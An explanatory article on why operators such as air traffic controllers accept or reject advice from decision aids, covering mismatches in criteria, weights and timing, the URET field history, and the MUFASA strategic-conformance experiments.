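# When decision aids and experienced operators decide differently: confusion, disengagement and the case for letting experts set the scope of automation

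## What does it mean for a decision aid to decide differently from its operator?

A decision aid is a system that ranks options or recommends an action but leaves the final decision to a person. Hospitals, child-welfare offices, warehouses, warships and air traffic control centres all use them. The operator is the trained controller, clinician or dispatcher who does the task and is responsible for the decision. Operators sometimes reject or misread advice that is safe and workable, and one explanation is that the aid and the operator weigh the same situation differently.

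Air traffic control has the most direct experiments on this question. En-route controllers guide aircraft through a block of airspace, and their first duty is to keep the aircraft apart. Two aircraft are in conflict when their present courses would bring them closer together than the permitted minimum. Engineers have worked for decades on software that finds such conflicts and proposes solutions, but Zou, Lyu and Borst (2026), in *Solution Space Path Planning*, note that only a few of these tools have reached operational use. They attribute this to limited acceptance by controllers, because the tools are opaque, may miss parts of the operational context, or do not fit the way controllers think and work.

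### One conflict, four safe answers

In *Strategic Conformance*, a doctoral thesis on why controllers accept or refuse automated advice, Westin (2017) works through a simple conflict between two aircraft. Aircraft A and B are of the same type and fly at the same speed on courses that cross at a right angle. If nobody acts, they will reach the crossing point at the same time. Using only heading changes, the controller can keep them safely apart in four ways: turn A behind B, turn B behind A, turn B in front of A, or turn both a little.

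Which of them is best depends on the goal. Under the international right-of-way rules, the aircraft that has the other on its right gives way, so A should pass behind B. Controllers often say they would turn one aircraft behind the other without regard to those rules, because this solution needs little monitoring afterwards ("set-and-forget"). Another common preference is to turn both aircraft slightly, which keeps each close to its planned track and shares the inconvenience. Passing B in front of A adds miles and probably requires more monitoring. Westin grants that it may seem unreasonable but still considers it viable. Controllers could also change an aircraft's speed or level, and even after settling on a turn, they must choose when to order it.

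A criterion is a consideration that bears on the decision, such as extra miles, fuel or how much monitoring a solution will need. A weight is how much a criterion counts relative to the others. A strategy is how a person or system reaches a choice, including what they take into account, in what order, and when they stop. An advisory is a single recommendation ("turn A right by 15 degrees") that the operator may accept, change or reject, and an override is a decision to depart from it. A mismatch is any difference between aid and operator in criteria, weights, strategy or timing, whether or not either is wrong.

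### Where the two can part

Decision aids and operators differ most plainly in the criteria they use to choose a solution. Conflict-solving algorithms typically minimise quantities such as fuel burn or deviation from the planned path, whereas controllers, according to the literature Westin reviews, look for solutions that take little effort and are still efficient and robust. Some of what controllers care about is also hard to write as a formula. Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* that a sector boundary is easy to express mathematically but that a preference for standard flows, tidy headings and natural-looking manoeuvres is not. An optimiser can therefore produce a path that satisfies every constraint and still looks erratic to a controller. This can also be a practical problem, because such a path may be awkward to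 put into the standard phrases controllers use to instruct pilots by radio.

A decision aid and its operator can agree completely on the criteria and still weight them differently. Suppose, in an invented example from naval air defence, that two unidentified contacts appear on a radar screen and an officer must decide which to examine first. (Real displays of this general kind exist. In *Heuristic Automation for Decluttering Tactical Displays*, St John, Smallman and colleagues gave experienced US Navy users one whose algorithm continuously rated aircraft for threat.) The aid and the officer score each contact from 0 to 10 on speed, closeness and doubt about its identity, and they agree on every score. Each then multiplies the scores by a set of weights and adds up the results. The aid uses weights of 0.6 for speed, 0.3 for closeness and 0.1 for doubt; the officer uses 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5.

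| Contact | Speed | Closeness | Doubt about identity | Total with the aid's weights | Total with the officer's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 2 | 6.8 | 4.0 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 9 | 5.1 | 7.1 |

The aid ranks A first and the officer ranks B first. More or better data would not resolve this difference, because it does not come from the data.

Whether two people choose differently depends on whether their weights fall on opposite sides of the point where the ranking reverses, not on how far apart the weights are. If closeness keeps a weight of 0.3 and speed and doubt share the remaining 0.7, the ranking reverses when the weight on speed passes roughly 0.46. Two people who give speed 0.45 and 0.47 will therefore choose different contacts, while two who give it 0.50 and 0.70 will choose the same one. If B outscored A on all three criteria, no set of weights could put A first. Differences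 in weighting matter when each option is better on at least one criterion, as with the four turns.

An aid and its operator can also use different decision rules. Westin cites research in which controllers mostly satisfice, using rules of thumb and stopping once they find an option that is good enough, while conflict-solving software typically optimises, comparing all the options and taking the best. The officer could use exactly the aid's weights but take contacts in the order in which they appear and go to the first that scores at least 5. If B appears first, its 5.1 is enough and the officer turns to B, while the aid still recommends A.

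The remaining source of difference is timing and thresholds, and Westin suggests that deciding when to step in may be the most pressing mismatch in air traffic control. Suppose the aid raises an alert at a score of 5 and the officer acts only at 7. If contact A scores 6.8, the aid sounds an alarm while the officer waits, even though both rank A first. Controllers constantly choose between acting early, which spares them from monitoring a developing conflict, and waiting, which brings more information and, in a busy spell, lets them deal with something more urgent. Fixed software thresholds generally do not adjust to workload. Westin reports that controllers found the User Request Evaluation Tool, a conflict-detection aid, too slow because its advice often reached them after they had detected the conflict themselves. They used it instead to amend routes and to replace flight strips, the slips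 on which they keep the details of each flight.

A later simulation study gives a reason for caution about treating the software's threshold as objective and the controller's as a habit. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* describes trials in Italy and Sweden by Westin, Borst and colleagues. They built an "optimal" adviser for each trial with the same type of learning algorithm, but gave it different options for how far to look ahead and how much separation to aim for. In Italy its advice came 20 seconds into the traffic scenario, with a target separation of about 7 nautical miles. In Sweden it came after 96 to 114 seconds, with a target of more than 10. Both were optimal within the options the designers had allowed. The researchers concluded that what counts as optimal depends partly on the user's preferences.

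### Different is not the same as wrong

An advisory is in error when it fails at what the task requires, for example when the aircraft still come too close or the patient does not have the disease. A mismatch is a difference between the aid's decision and the operator's, and it can occur without an error. An aid can also agree with its operator when both are wrong. One objection to the Controller Resolution Assistant (CORA), a European tool whose designers modelled it on controllers' own strategies, was that software that copies controllers will copy their mistakes. Measuring the effect of mismatch by itself therefore requires holding correctness constant, as Westin did by giving controllers only advisories that would solve the conflict.

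An aid and its operator can also reach the same answer in different ways. Westin calls the answer the product and the way of reaching it the process. A controller may turn aircraft A behind aircraft B because the pair will then need no more monitoring, while an aid may recommend the same turn because it burns the least fuel. Because their reasons differ, they may disagree in another situation.

Suppose a second officer assesses the two radar contacts with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. This officer scores A at 6.1 and B at 5.6, and so agrees with the aid that A comes first. If B then moves nearer and its closeness score rises from 6 to 8, the officer puts B ahead by 6.2 to 6.1, while the aid still puts A ahead by 6.8 to 5.7. An officer who had repeatedly seen the aid agree would have had no warning of this disagreement. Past agreement is only weak evidence of a shared process unless the cases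 included some in which different weights would have led to different answers.

### Strategic conformance

Researchers on air traffic control call the opposite of a mismatch strategic conformance. In *Mismatches between Automation and Human Strategies*, an early paper from MUFASA, a project within the European programme for modernising air traffic management, Westin, Hilburn and Borst (2011) described it briefly as the fit between human and machine strategies, and more fully as the extent to which automation's performance and underlying processes resemble those of the human. Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013) kept the brief wording in a paper of almost the same name, *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies*, which reported an experiment with professional controllers.

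The thesis defined strategic conformance more tightly, as the degree to which a decision aid's apparent problem-solving style matches that of the individual operator. The style is only apparent because a controller sees the advice and has to guess at the reasoning. A footnote in the 2011 paper had already noted that outward similarity does not establish similarity of process, and that much the same is true between people. Relying on apparent style makes the concept easier to test but weaker than it sounds, because an aid that reaches a controller's preferred solution by a very different process counts as conformal for as long as the solutions coincide.

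The aid is matched to an individual controller because controllers differ. The designers of CORA had looked for a set of strategies that would suit most controllers, but in small trials controllers spent much of their time searching CORA's list for a solution they liked. Those in Lisbon tended to prefer turns, while those in Malmö tended to prefer changes of level. Matching an individual makes sense only if that controller solves the same conflict in much the same way each time.

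Westin expected conformance to help most when an aid is new. An operator who recognises the solution will probably infer a familiar reason for it and need less effort to check it. This is a hypothesis about acceptance, and he did not expect conformal solutions to be better.

### Misuse, disuse and two claims

The usual terms for problems in how people use automation, misuse and disuse, come from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead people to monitor poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse, which they said was commonly caused by false alarms. More recent definitions often take into account how good the automation is. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of when people delegate questions to a computer partner, describes misuse as over-reliance on unreliable automation and disuse as under-reliance on reliable automation. It also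 cites a 2025 review by Hemmer and colleagues, who found that under-reliance was more common than over-reliance, though with large differences between contexts.

Mismatch doesn't fit these categories well. If the aid advises turning one aircraft and the controller turns both, the controller is underusing a reliable tool only if reliability means success by the tool's own criteria. False alarms are a borderline case. Each one is an error, but how many to tolerate for every real event caught depends on how heavily someone weighs false alarms against missed events, and a designer and an operator can weigh them differently without either being mistaken.

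The first of two claims to test is that mismatch does harm by confusing operators or disengaging them. Confusion means that the operator cannot tell why the aid gave its advice or what it will advise next. Disengagement means that the operator stops putting effort into the joint decision, either by ignoring the aid or by accepting its advice unexamined. (Parasuraman and Riley use the same word for simply switching automation off.) The US Federal Aviation Administration considers this effort necessary for safe operation. *Ch3 Automation*, part of its design guidance, requires users to keep an active role at every level of automation, on the grounds that nobody can stay aware of a system's state passively. But a controller who studies an advisory, understands exactly what it would achieve and prefers another turn is neither confused nor disengaged, so a low acceptance rate alone cannot establish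 the first claim.

The second claim is that designers can reduce harmful mismatches by consulting subject-matter experts, people with long practical experience of the task, before they build the automation. In its full form, this means expert-scoped automation, in which experts help decide which tasks the aid will take on, which criteria it will use and where its limits lie. Designers already draw on expert practice to some extent, but there is little evidence so far that this helps. Zou and colleagues designed their route-planning algorithm around the constraints that controllers apply, but did not test with users whether it is easier to interpret. Kent and colleagues gave their agent a library of strategies informed by expert controllers, and report from preliminary walkthroughs with UK controllers that its behaviour is consistent with expert reasoning. These walkthroughs cannot show whether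 controllers would work better with this agent than with one built without expert input.

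## Why do experienced operators and algorithms weigh things differently?

Experienced people working under time pressure often do not compare options. The psychologist Gary Klein reached this view in the 1980s after interviewing fire commanders about difficult incidents, and he called the process recognition-primed decision making. Commanders recognise a fire as a familiar kind, so they know what goal to pursue, which few cues to watch, what to expect next and how to respond to fires of that kind. If there is time, they imagine carrying out the usual response in this particular building. They go ahead if it seems likely to work, but if they foresee a problem, they adapt it or consider the next response that comes to mind. When events contradict their expectations, they reconsider what kind of fire it is.

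Unlike the weights in the naval example's table of scores, a commander's weights are implicit and show only in which cues they check first and how much contrary evidence they need to change their mind.

Herbert Simon coined the term satisficing in the 1950s for taking the first option that is good enough. He expected people's standard for "good enough" to rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce. His account is compatible with Klein's, but Simon described how a search ends, while Klein argued that experts usually don't need to search much because their first idea is good enough.

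A typical conflict-solving algorithm starts from a cost function. For each possible manoeuvre *x* it computes something like

C(*x*) = *w*₁ × extra miles + *w*₂ × fuel + *w*₃ × delay,

discards every manoeuvre that would bring two aircraft closer than the permitted minimum, and returns the one with the lowest cost. Two things follow from this form. A consideration with no term in the function has a weight of exactly zero, however much it matters to the controller. And a manoeuvre that is better by a tenth of a mile wins, where a controller who satisfices would treat the two as equally good and use whichever came to mind first.

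### How US Navy personnel judge an aircraft

In the late 1980s, the crew of the USS Vincennes mistook a harmless aircraft for a threat, and the crew of the USS Stark failed to recognise a real one. These incidents gave the US Navy a strong reason to study how its people weigh evidence, and it funded a research programme on tactical decisions under stress. The programme produced a prototype decision aid that listed the evidence for and against the current assessment of a radar contact and used an algorithm to rank contacts by threat. Experienced personnel thought the ranking algorithm was too simple.

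Liebhaber and Feher's *Air Threat Assessment* summarises the studies that followed. The participants were Navy personnel with an average of three and a half years at sea in air defence roles. They had worked in the combat information centres of ships with Aegis, the Navy's main air defence system. The researchers identified 18 cues that these operators use to judge an aircraft, though each participant typically used between 6 and 13. The researchers gave more weight to cues that participants used more often and earlier.

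The six most important cues were, in order, the country the aircraft had probably come from, its response to the electronic signal that identifies friendly aircraft, intelligence reports, its altitude, its closeness to a commercial air route, and the type of radar it was using. The other 12 of the 18 cues included speed, distance and closest point of approach, which an engineer might consider the obvious measures of danger. Most of the top six help identify an aircraft but give little indication of how soon it could do harm.

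Participants first guessed the type of aircraft, such as an airliner or a tactical military jet. Each type had what the researchers called a template, which listed the relevant cues, the expected range of values for each, and a baseline threat rating. Participants then checked the cues in a fairly fixed order, starting with origin and electronic identification. The better an aircraft fitted the template, the less threatening they rated it.

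When a cue contradicted the template, the researchers found no evidence that participants switched to another. Participants kept the first one and accommodated the cue. In about 36 per cent of such cases they explained the cue, either by attributing it to some other cause or by suggesting what the aircraft might be trying to do. They held to their templates more firmly than Klein's account would suggest, since the commanders he describes reconsider the situation when their expectations fail. Still, one surprising value among the six leading cues was likely to change the threat rating, and such individual cues influenced participants more than the overall pattern did.

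Liebhaber and Feher also argue that participants were not simply adding up evidence, because the rating did not depend on how many cues they had examined. That rules out a plain count of warning signs, but participants could still have been using a sum in which reassuring cues subtract from the total. The researchers' own model moves the rating both up and down.

Their algorithm follows the same steps as the participants. It always evaluates the six leading cues and stops if all of them fit the template. If one does not, the algorithm reduces the fit by that cue's weight and continues through the remaining cues until the fit returns to 100 per cent or no cues are left. Each cue's value also adjusts the 1-to-7 threat rating. For an aircraft near a coast, for example, a speed of 250 knots adds 0.2 to the rating and a speed of 500 knots adds 1.8.

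The researchers compared the algorithm's ratings with those of 17 experienced participants and found a correlation of 0.71, within the range of variation among the experts themselves. This result is encouraging but imprecise. An ordinary two-sided test would give the reported p-value of 0.022 for a correlation of that size with about ten data points, and with so few, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.15 to above 0.9. The comparison data also came from the same series of studies that had informed the model. The correlation measures how closely the algorithm matched the experts rather than how accurately it assessed aircraft, although the algorithm did rate enemy aircraft as more threatening than friendly ones.

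Liebhaber and Feher recommended that a display list the cues in the order that users consider important, but also show how far each cue had moved the overall rating, because people may rely too much on the first few. They treated the order of the cues as expertise to preserve and the reliance on a few of them as a bias to correct, although they could not distinguish expertise from bias using only the data on how participants behaved.

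### Why a designer's weights differ

Designers tend to optimise what they can measure. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) describes the Center TRACON Automation System, a set of tools for managing arrivals at busy airports. Its planning component was designed to find the best overall flow of traffic and the lowest fuel use for each aircraft, within the limits of the runways and aircraft. One estimate put the saving at 45 to 135 kilograms of fuel per landing. The council warned that such a tool could also advise manoeuvres that made the airspace considerably more complex, and so harder for controllers to track. Nobody had yet reported this happening, but complexity has no agreed unit comparable to a kilogram of fuel, so designers could easily leave it out of a cost function.

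Operators also know things that aren't in the data. The council said that a planning tool might lack information about hazards, such as weather, that a controller normally considers. It also judged that controllers with accurate and lasting information can solve problems better than automation when the solution calls for creativity or for knowledge from a distantly related field. Suppose an aid recommends the shortest route, but the controller has just heard from a pilot that it runs through severe turbulence. The controller and the aid disagree because they have different information, not because they weigh the same information differently. Unlike the disagreement about the two radar contacts, this one would disappear if the aid had the pilot's report.

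The operator has to manage the results of a decision for the next ten minutes and takes that work into account when choosing. This explains the appeal of a "set-and-forget" solution. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two turns would both keep a pair of aircraft safely apart. The first adds four miles and requires one later check. The second adds two miles but requires ten checks, because the aircraft pass closer to the minimum. An algorithm that counts only miles chooses the second. A controller prefers the first if avoiding one check is worth more than about 0.22 extra miles (the two additional miles divided by the nine checks saved).

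A controller's willingness to make an extra check depends on how busy they are. On a quiet night the check takes little effort, and the shorter route may be the better choice. With fifteen other aircraft to watch, the same controller may gladly send one of them two miles out of its way to avoid the check. Choosing a method partly to keep the work manageable is known as workload regulation, and it means that a controller's weights can change within a single shift. An aid with fixed weights will match that controller at some traffic levels and not at others, even if its designers' original measurements were perfect.

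Operators also have to answer for their decisions. Corker, Howard and Mooij (2005), in *Adaptation and adoption of technologies*, point out that the people who run the airspace remain responsible for its safe and efficient operation, and liable if either fails. Their report, on the US conflict-detection aid called the User Request Evaluation Tool (URET), notes that before the tool came into use, the controllers' union negotiated limited immunity for operational errors, the cases in which aircraft come closer than the rules allow. Evidently controllers thought a new tool could get them into trouble. A cost function that counts only miles and fuel ignores the possibility that the controller will have to explain a decision to an investigator, so it can recommend a solution that is slightly more efficient but much harder to defend.

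Sometimes, though, operators are more cautious simply because they can't predict as well as the tool. In early trials of URET at Indianapolis, controllers with the tool ordered fewer manoeuvres and still kept aircraft apart. According to the National Research Council, a controller without it might judge that two flight paths could conflict and act to be safe, when a longer and more accurate prediction would have shown that they did not. Acting was a reasonable response to uncertainty, but the tool could reduce that uncertainty. Not every habit of experienced operators is therefore a considered weighting that software should follow.

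Designers also have to set alert thresholds. Predictions become less certain the further ahead they reach, so designers must decide how far ahead a tool should predict and how likely a conflict must be before the tool reports it. URET predicted conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead and marked likely ones in red and possible ones in amber. These choices are engineering judgements, and an operator can have good reason to ignore an alert even if they agree with the designer about how bad each kind of error is.

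Suppose checking an alert takes one unit of effort and overlooking a real conflict does harm equal to 50 units. Checking is then worthwhile whenever the probability of a conflict is above 1 in 50, or 2 per cent. But a controller may expect to notice four out of five such conflicts later, with time to act. The expected harm from ignoring an alert about a real conflict is then only 10 units, and checking is worthwhile only above 10 per cent. If the tool raises an alert for a conflict with a probability of 5 per cent, both the designer who included it and the controller who ignores it are right. They agree on the probability and on how bad a collision would be, but disagree about whether this is the last chance to prevent one. The controller may be overconfident about noticing the conflict later.

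### What controllers did with URET

The history of URET shows all of these differences, as well as a larger one about the tool's purpose. The MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, developed it with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Field trials began in 1996 with a version that looked for conflicts when a controller asked it to, but according to MITRE, a version that checked continuously soon replaced it. Six US control centres were using the production version by April 2002, and four more by early 2004.

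Two people often run a block of airspace together. The radar controller talks to the pilots and deals with the traffic now in the sector, while the radar associate helps and plans ahead. The designers intended URET mainly for the associate. It would warn of a conflict up to 20 minutes in advance, and the associate would test a change of route or level on the screen (a "trial plan") and solve the problem before it reached the radar controller.

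In *Analysis for Enabling Benefits at User Request Evaluation Tool (URET) Field Sites*, Walker (2004) found that use in the field was different. Walker worked at MITRE, whose staff visited the centres in 2003 and 2004 to see how controllers used the tool. Controllers valued it, as Westin also reports, for replacing flight strips and amending routes, and especially for making it easy to send an aircraft directly to a point further along its route. But many of them did not systematically pay attention to the conflict warnings.

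Their reasons closely match the differences already described. Warnings came on average about 12 minutes before the predicted conflict, which could be further ahead than a radar controller's responsibilities extended. The list included muted alerts about aircraft that did not yet have clearance for the route in question, and controllers found these distracting. It also didn't show which other aircraft was involved. Some controllers took pride in knowing everything happening in their sector and saw no need for the warnings, and some looked at a predicted conflict but used a traditional solution. Westin reports the opposite complaint, that the advice came too late. Both complaints make sense if controllers prefer to deal with a conflict at a particular moment and the tool's warnings often come before or after it.

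In 2004, Corker and colleagues observed 192 controllers in 18 sectors at four centres for more than 48 hours. The tool produced between 8 and 24 alerts an hour on average. Over the whole period, controllers opened eight alerts and used the tool to examine the potential conflict. If the hourly rate held throughout, there were roughly 380 to 1,150 alerts, and controllers examined about 1 or 2 per cent of them with the tool. They may have noticed more, because the count would miss a controller who read an alert and checked it against the radar screen.

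This behaviour was consistent with what the controllers' employer had told them. The FAA's *Chapter 13. Decision Support Tools*, which set out the procedures for URET, told them to consider solutions to an alert "when sector priorities permit". Training material that Walker quotes warned associates not to get carried away with trial planning and not to neglect the radar controller. Walker thought such messages undervalued the associate's role as a planner. The messages also suggest that the mismatch was partly between the tool and the organisation that had bought it. The designers gave planning ahead a high weight, but controllers followed rules and training that gave it a low one.

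URET then changed the conditions it was designed for. Because it reduced the work of handling flight data, sectors had only one controller more of the time, an effect that Walker describes as unexpected. That controller had to concentrate on the radar screen, while URET was on a separate display with its own keyboard. A controller who used the conflict warnings when working as the associate might ignore them when working alone, so the weight given to the warnings depended as much on the post as on the person.

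Controllers did find a real use for URET. The FAA estimated, in a figure Walker cites, that the extra direct routes at the ten centres saved airlines 60,000 nautical miles of flying a day. This figure is the increase in route changes after the tool arrived multiplied by an average saving of about 4.5 miles, so it may include the effects of other changes in the same period. The National Research Council had already noted in the Indianapolis trials that URET helped controllers assess pilots' requests for different routes. It called this a less expected benefit, even though URET stands for User Request Evaluation Tool.

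Controllers had contributed substantially to the tool's functions and interface, according to the council, so a simple lack of consultation cannot explain what happened either. Corker and colleagues interviewed 21 people in early 2004 about the design of URET and concluded that the project had focused on how to build the system and much less on what system to build. It had given little attention to whether planning ahead was already part of controllers' work or would be a new task that had to fit around it. In a separate study of how controllers took up the tool, Bolic concluded that they rejected it in conflict situations because it did not reflect how they managed conflicts.

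Controllers also worked in different ways. Bolic and Hansen (2005), in *Automation adoption and adaptation*, noted that the use of URET varied between teams and between centres, and in many cases departed from what its designers had intended. A designer who wanted to copy controllers' priorities would have had to choose which controllers to follow.

### A score for a different question

URET's designers and the controllers agreed on the event it was supposed to predict, but in child welfare, designers and workers can disagree even about that. Kawakami, Sivaraman, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, interviewed and observed workers at an agency that uses the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. These workers take calls about suspected child abuse or neglect and decide whether the agency should investigate. The tool uses administrative records to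 give them a score from 1 to 20 that reflects how likely the authorities are to remove the child from home within two years.

The workers, however, were mainly concerned with whether the child was safe now and whether the reported events justified an investigation. They also had information that the score did not use, above all what the caller had alleged. Suppose a neighbour reports a toddler alone in a flat tonight, and the family has never had contact with the authorities. The two-year score may be low even though the call is urgent. Or suppose a caller makes a trivial complaint about a family with a long official history. A high score would be no reason to send anyone round this week. In both cases, the worker could be right to depart from the score even if it was accurate.

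Choosing removal from home as the outcome to predict is an example of optimising what can be measured. Removal leaves a record, whereas much abuse never does, so removal is more practical to predict. But officials and courts decide on removal, so a model that predicts it is partly predicting what they will do. Changing the weights on the model's inputs would not bring it closer to the workers' concern, because it would still predict removal.

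For the same reason, an override of the screening score does not show that the worker thought the prediction was wrong, and it may not even show what the worker thought was important. Kawakami and colleagues found that organisational pressures and incentives also affected how far workers relied on the score. A worker who follows the score to avoid having to justify an override leaves the same record as one who agrees with it.

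## What happens when advice matches or departs from the operator's own way of deciding?

Operators in the field override advice for several reasons, so their overrides cannot show how much a difference in approach matters by itself. To isolate its effect, the MUFASA researchers recorded how air traffic controllers solved a set of conflicts. A few weeks later, they deceived the same controllers by presenting the recorded solutions as advice from a new automated tool. Half of the advisories repeated the controller's own earlier solution to the same conflict, and half repeated a colleague's different solution. All of the solutions would keep the aircraft safely apart.

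The recordings avoided a problem that had limited earlier projects such as CORA. Even an algorithm modelled closely on controllers is not guaranteed to do what a particular controller would have done, whereas a replay of that controller's own recorded decisions is.

### The MUFASA experiment

Sixteen professional controllers from the Shannon control centre in Ireland took part. According to Westin, twelve handled en-route traffic, three were finishing their en-route training and one worked in a tower. Most were qualified, but they had only two and a half years' experience on average.

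Each controller handled sixteen two-minute traffic scenarios without advice in the first week and the same traffic with advice in the fourth. The simulator showed a square of airspace 50 nautical miles across and ran at four times normal speed. All the aircraft stayed at one altitude, so controllers could change only heading and speed. When they selected an aircraft, a ring around it marked the headings that would lead to a conflict.

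The sixteen scenarios came from only four traffic patterns, each with one planned conflict. The researchers rotated each pattern into four versions, renamed the entry and exit points, and added other aircraft as a distraction. Controllers later said they had not recognised any of the advice as their own.

In the assisted runs, the tool selected one of the two aircraft, drew a new heading or speed for it, and gave the controller 15 seconds to accept or reject the advice. Controllers knew that every advisory would solve the conflict, though not necessarily in the best way. For non-matching advice, the researchers used a colleague's solution that moved the other aircraft or used a different kind of instruction. They also varied how busy the traffic was and whether an unanswered advisory lapsed or took effect. The latter made no detectable difference because controllers seldom let the time run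 out.

| Measure | Controller's own solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Advisories accepted | 192 of 256 (75.0%) | 145 of 256 (56.6%) |
| Average agreement, in standard deviations from the mean | +0.23 | −0.23 |
| Average response time | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| Response time when accepting | 4.4 seconds | 5.0 seconds |
| Response time when rejecting | 6.0 seconds | 7.2 seconds |

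Controllers accepted 337 of 512 advisories. They accepted their own solutions more often (p = 0.005), agreed with them more (p = 0.001) and responded to them faster (p = 0.007). The totals are puzzling, since sixteen controllers with sixteen assisted scenarios each would have received 256 advisories. But the significance tests compared sixteen controllers rather than hundreds of advisories, so the results depend little on the count.

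The amount of traffic affected acceptance almost exactly as much as whose solution it was. Controllers accepted 74.6 per cent of advisories in busy traffic and 57.0 per cent in quiet traffic. Westin suggests that under time pressure they did not fully evaluate the advice. The agreement ratings are consistent with this, as the gap between ratings of controllers' own and colleagues' solutions was about 0.6 standard deviations in quiet traffic and 0.3 in busy traffic, but the difference between the two gaps was not statistically significant (p = 0.095). If Westin is right, a high acceptance rate during a busy period is poor evidence that the advice suits the people accepting it.

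About a third of the extra second that controllers spent on colleagues' solutions arose because they rejected those solutions more often, and rejecting an advisory took longer than accepting one. The rest of the gap remains when acceptances are compared only with acceptances and rejections only with rejections. Rejections of very different solutions were the slowest responses of all, although Westin had expected them to be quick because the mismatch would be obvious. Perhaps controllers need to work out an unfamiliar solution before they feel able to refuse it. But response times cannot show whether a controller was confused or careful, and the researchers measured acceptance, agreement and speed rather than confusion or disengagement. Matching advice made no significant difference to how difficult controllers rated each scenario, although the rating covered the whole two minutes and not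 just the moment of advice.

Part of the advantage could also come from some solutions being better than others. Westin acknowledges that the planned conflicts favoured certain solutions, for example because they required a shorter detour. Suppose that 12 of 16 controllers solve a conflict with a good turn and 4 with a poorer one, and that everyone, whatever they did the first time, accepts the good turn 80 per cent of the time and the poorer one 40 per cent. The 12 receive the good turn as their own solution and the poorer one as a colleague's, while the 4 receive them the other way round. Acceptance is then 70 per cent for own solutions and 50 per cent for colleagues' solutions. This gap is slightly larger than the real one of 18 points, even though nobody in the example favours a solution because it is their own. The researchers took non-matching solutions from any colleague who had a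 workable one. They could have ruled out this explanation by pairing controllers and exchanging their solutions, so that each solution appeared equally often in both conditions.

The MUFASA experiments varied whole solutions rather than the weights behind them, and two controllers can turn different aircraft even when they weigh everything the same way. The results therefore support the claim that controllers prefer advice that looks like what they did before. The experiments did not test whether controllers would also prefer an aid that shared their priorities but sometimes reached an unfamiliar answer.

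### Why did controllers reject their own solutions?

Controllers rejected 64 of the 256 advisories that repeated their own solutions. They rejected 111 of their colleagues' solutions, so showing controllers their own solutions eliminated only about two in five rejections. Westin considered whether the remaining rejections might reflect a bias against automation, a bias against advice from anyone, misunderstanding of the tool's suggestions, or inconsistency in how controllers solved the same conflict. He investigated these possibilities in two more experiments and a new analysis of the recorded solutions.

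To look for a bias against automation, he gave five experienced Swedish approach controllers, who guide aircraft near airports, advice that he attributed to another controller in one session and to an automated system in the other. This time he had each controller solve the same conflict four times beforehand, and based the matching advice on whatever pattern persisted.

The five controllers accepted 19 of the 20 advisories. The one they rejected was a matching solution with the automation label. Westin used no significance tests because there were so few participants, and acceptance was too close to complete for the source or the match to make a difference. The result cannot rule out a bias against automation, but it does show that controllers may accept advice for reasons that have little to do with its merits. Two of the five said they had accepted advisories they disagreed with, and Westin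 reports that none of the five inspected the conflict before accepting.

On a questionnaire comparing the two sources, two controllers were neutral throughout and the other three leaned slightly towards the human. They leaned most when asked which source had solved conflicts more as they would have done, even though both had given the same solutions. A label alone can apparently make advice seem more like one's own, which is a reason to be careful with any study that asks people how similar an aid is to them.

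Even the matching advice came earlier than these controllers acted on their own. It appeared 20 seconds into the scenario, whereas without advice they had first acted after 53 seconds on average and never before 32. Westin chose the early timing deliberately, because an advisory would have been pointless once the controller had solved the conflict. An advisory could therefore recommend the turn a controller preferred before that controller wanted to make it.

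Westin studied misunderstanding in an experiment with nine Swedish trainees who had a year of on-the-job training left. He compared two versions of the ring around the selected aircraft. One showed only the headings that would cause a conflict at the aircraft's present speed. The other showed triangular conflict zones across the full range of speeds the aircraft could fly, which made it easier to see where the other aircraft was and how to avoid it. He predicted that matching advice to a trainee's own way of deciding would help only with the simpler display, because the fuller one would let trainees understand the reason for an unfamiliar solution.

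The trainees accepted 14 of 18 matching advisories and 12 of 18 non-matching ones. They accepted 13 of 18 with either display. Neither the display nor the match had a significant effect on acceptance or agreement, and the predicted interaction did not appear. In questionnaires, the trainees strongly preferred the fuller display, which they found easier to understand. Westin notes that the acceptance result is in the same direction as MUFASA's, but a difference of two advisories in so small a group could easily be chance.

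With the fuller display, which showed the effects of speed, the trainees also began to change an aircraft's speed more often, either alone or combined with a turn. Westin had recorded their "own" solutions with the simpler display, so the trainees may no longer have preferred some of them. A new aid can change the habits its designers were trying to match, because an operator's way of deciding depends partly on the tools available.

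The best-supported explanation for the rejections comes from Westin's analysis of how controllers in all three experiments solved the repeated conflicts by hand. They were consistent about the broad type of solution, such as whether one aircraft should pass in front of or behind the other and whether to move one aircraft or both, but inconsistent about details, including the direction and size of a turn. Experienced controllers were slightly more consistent than trainees on one of the broad classifications.

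MUFASA's replays reproduced one particular turn in every detail, and controllers could only accept or reject it. A controller who agreed with the general idea but now wanted to turn ten degrees less had no way to say so. Rejecting the advice for that reason would not mean rejecting their own strategy. However, Westin's analysis of consistency was retrospective and does not show how many of the 64 rejections happened this way. The analysis also gives some support to the explanation that does not depend on personal preferences, because most controllers agreed on the basic geometry when a conflict favoured one type of solution.

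### Advice modelled on each controller

In real operations, an aid needs a model of how the controller decides, because a new conflict has no past solution to replay. In an experiment that Westin and colleagues summarise, van Rooijen and colleagues trained a separate model on each of twelve novices. These models performed better than ones trained on everyone's data together, and they predicted best for the most consistent novices.

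The European project MAHALO then tried personal advice with working controllers, in the Italian and Swedish trials whose two "optimal" advisers differed so much. Westin and colleagues report that 34 controllers took part (a companion paper, *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, gives 35). After discarding faulty data from two, the researchers analysed data from 18 controllers in Italy and 14 in Sweden. The Italian group averaged 21 years' experience and the Swedish group 16.5, far more than the controllers at Shannon.

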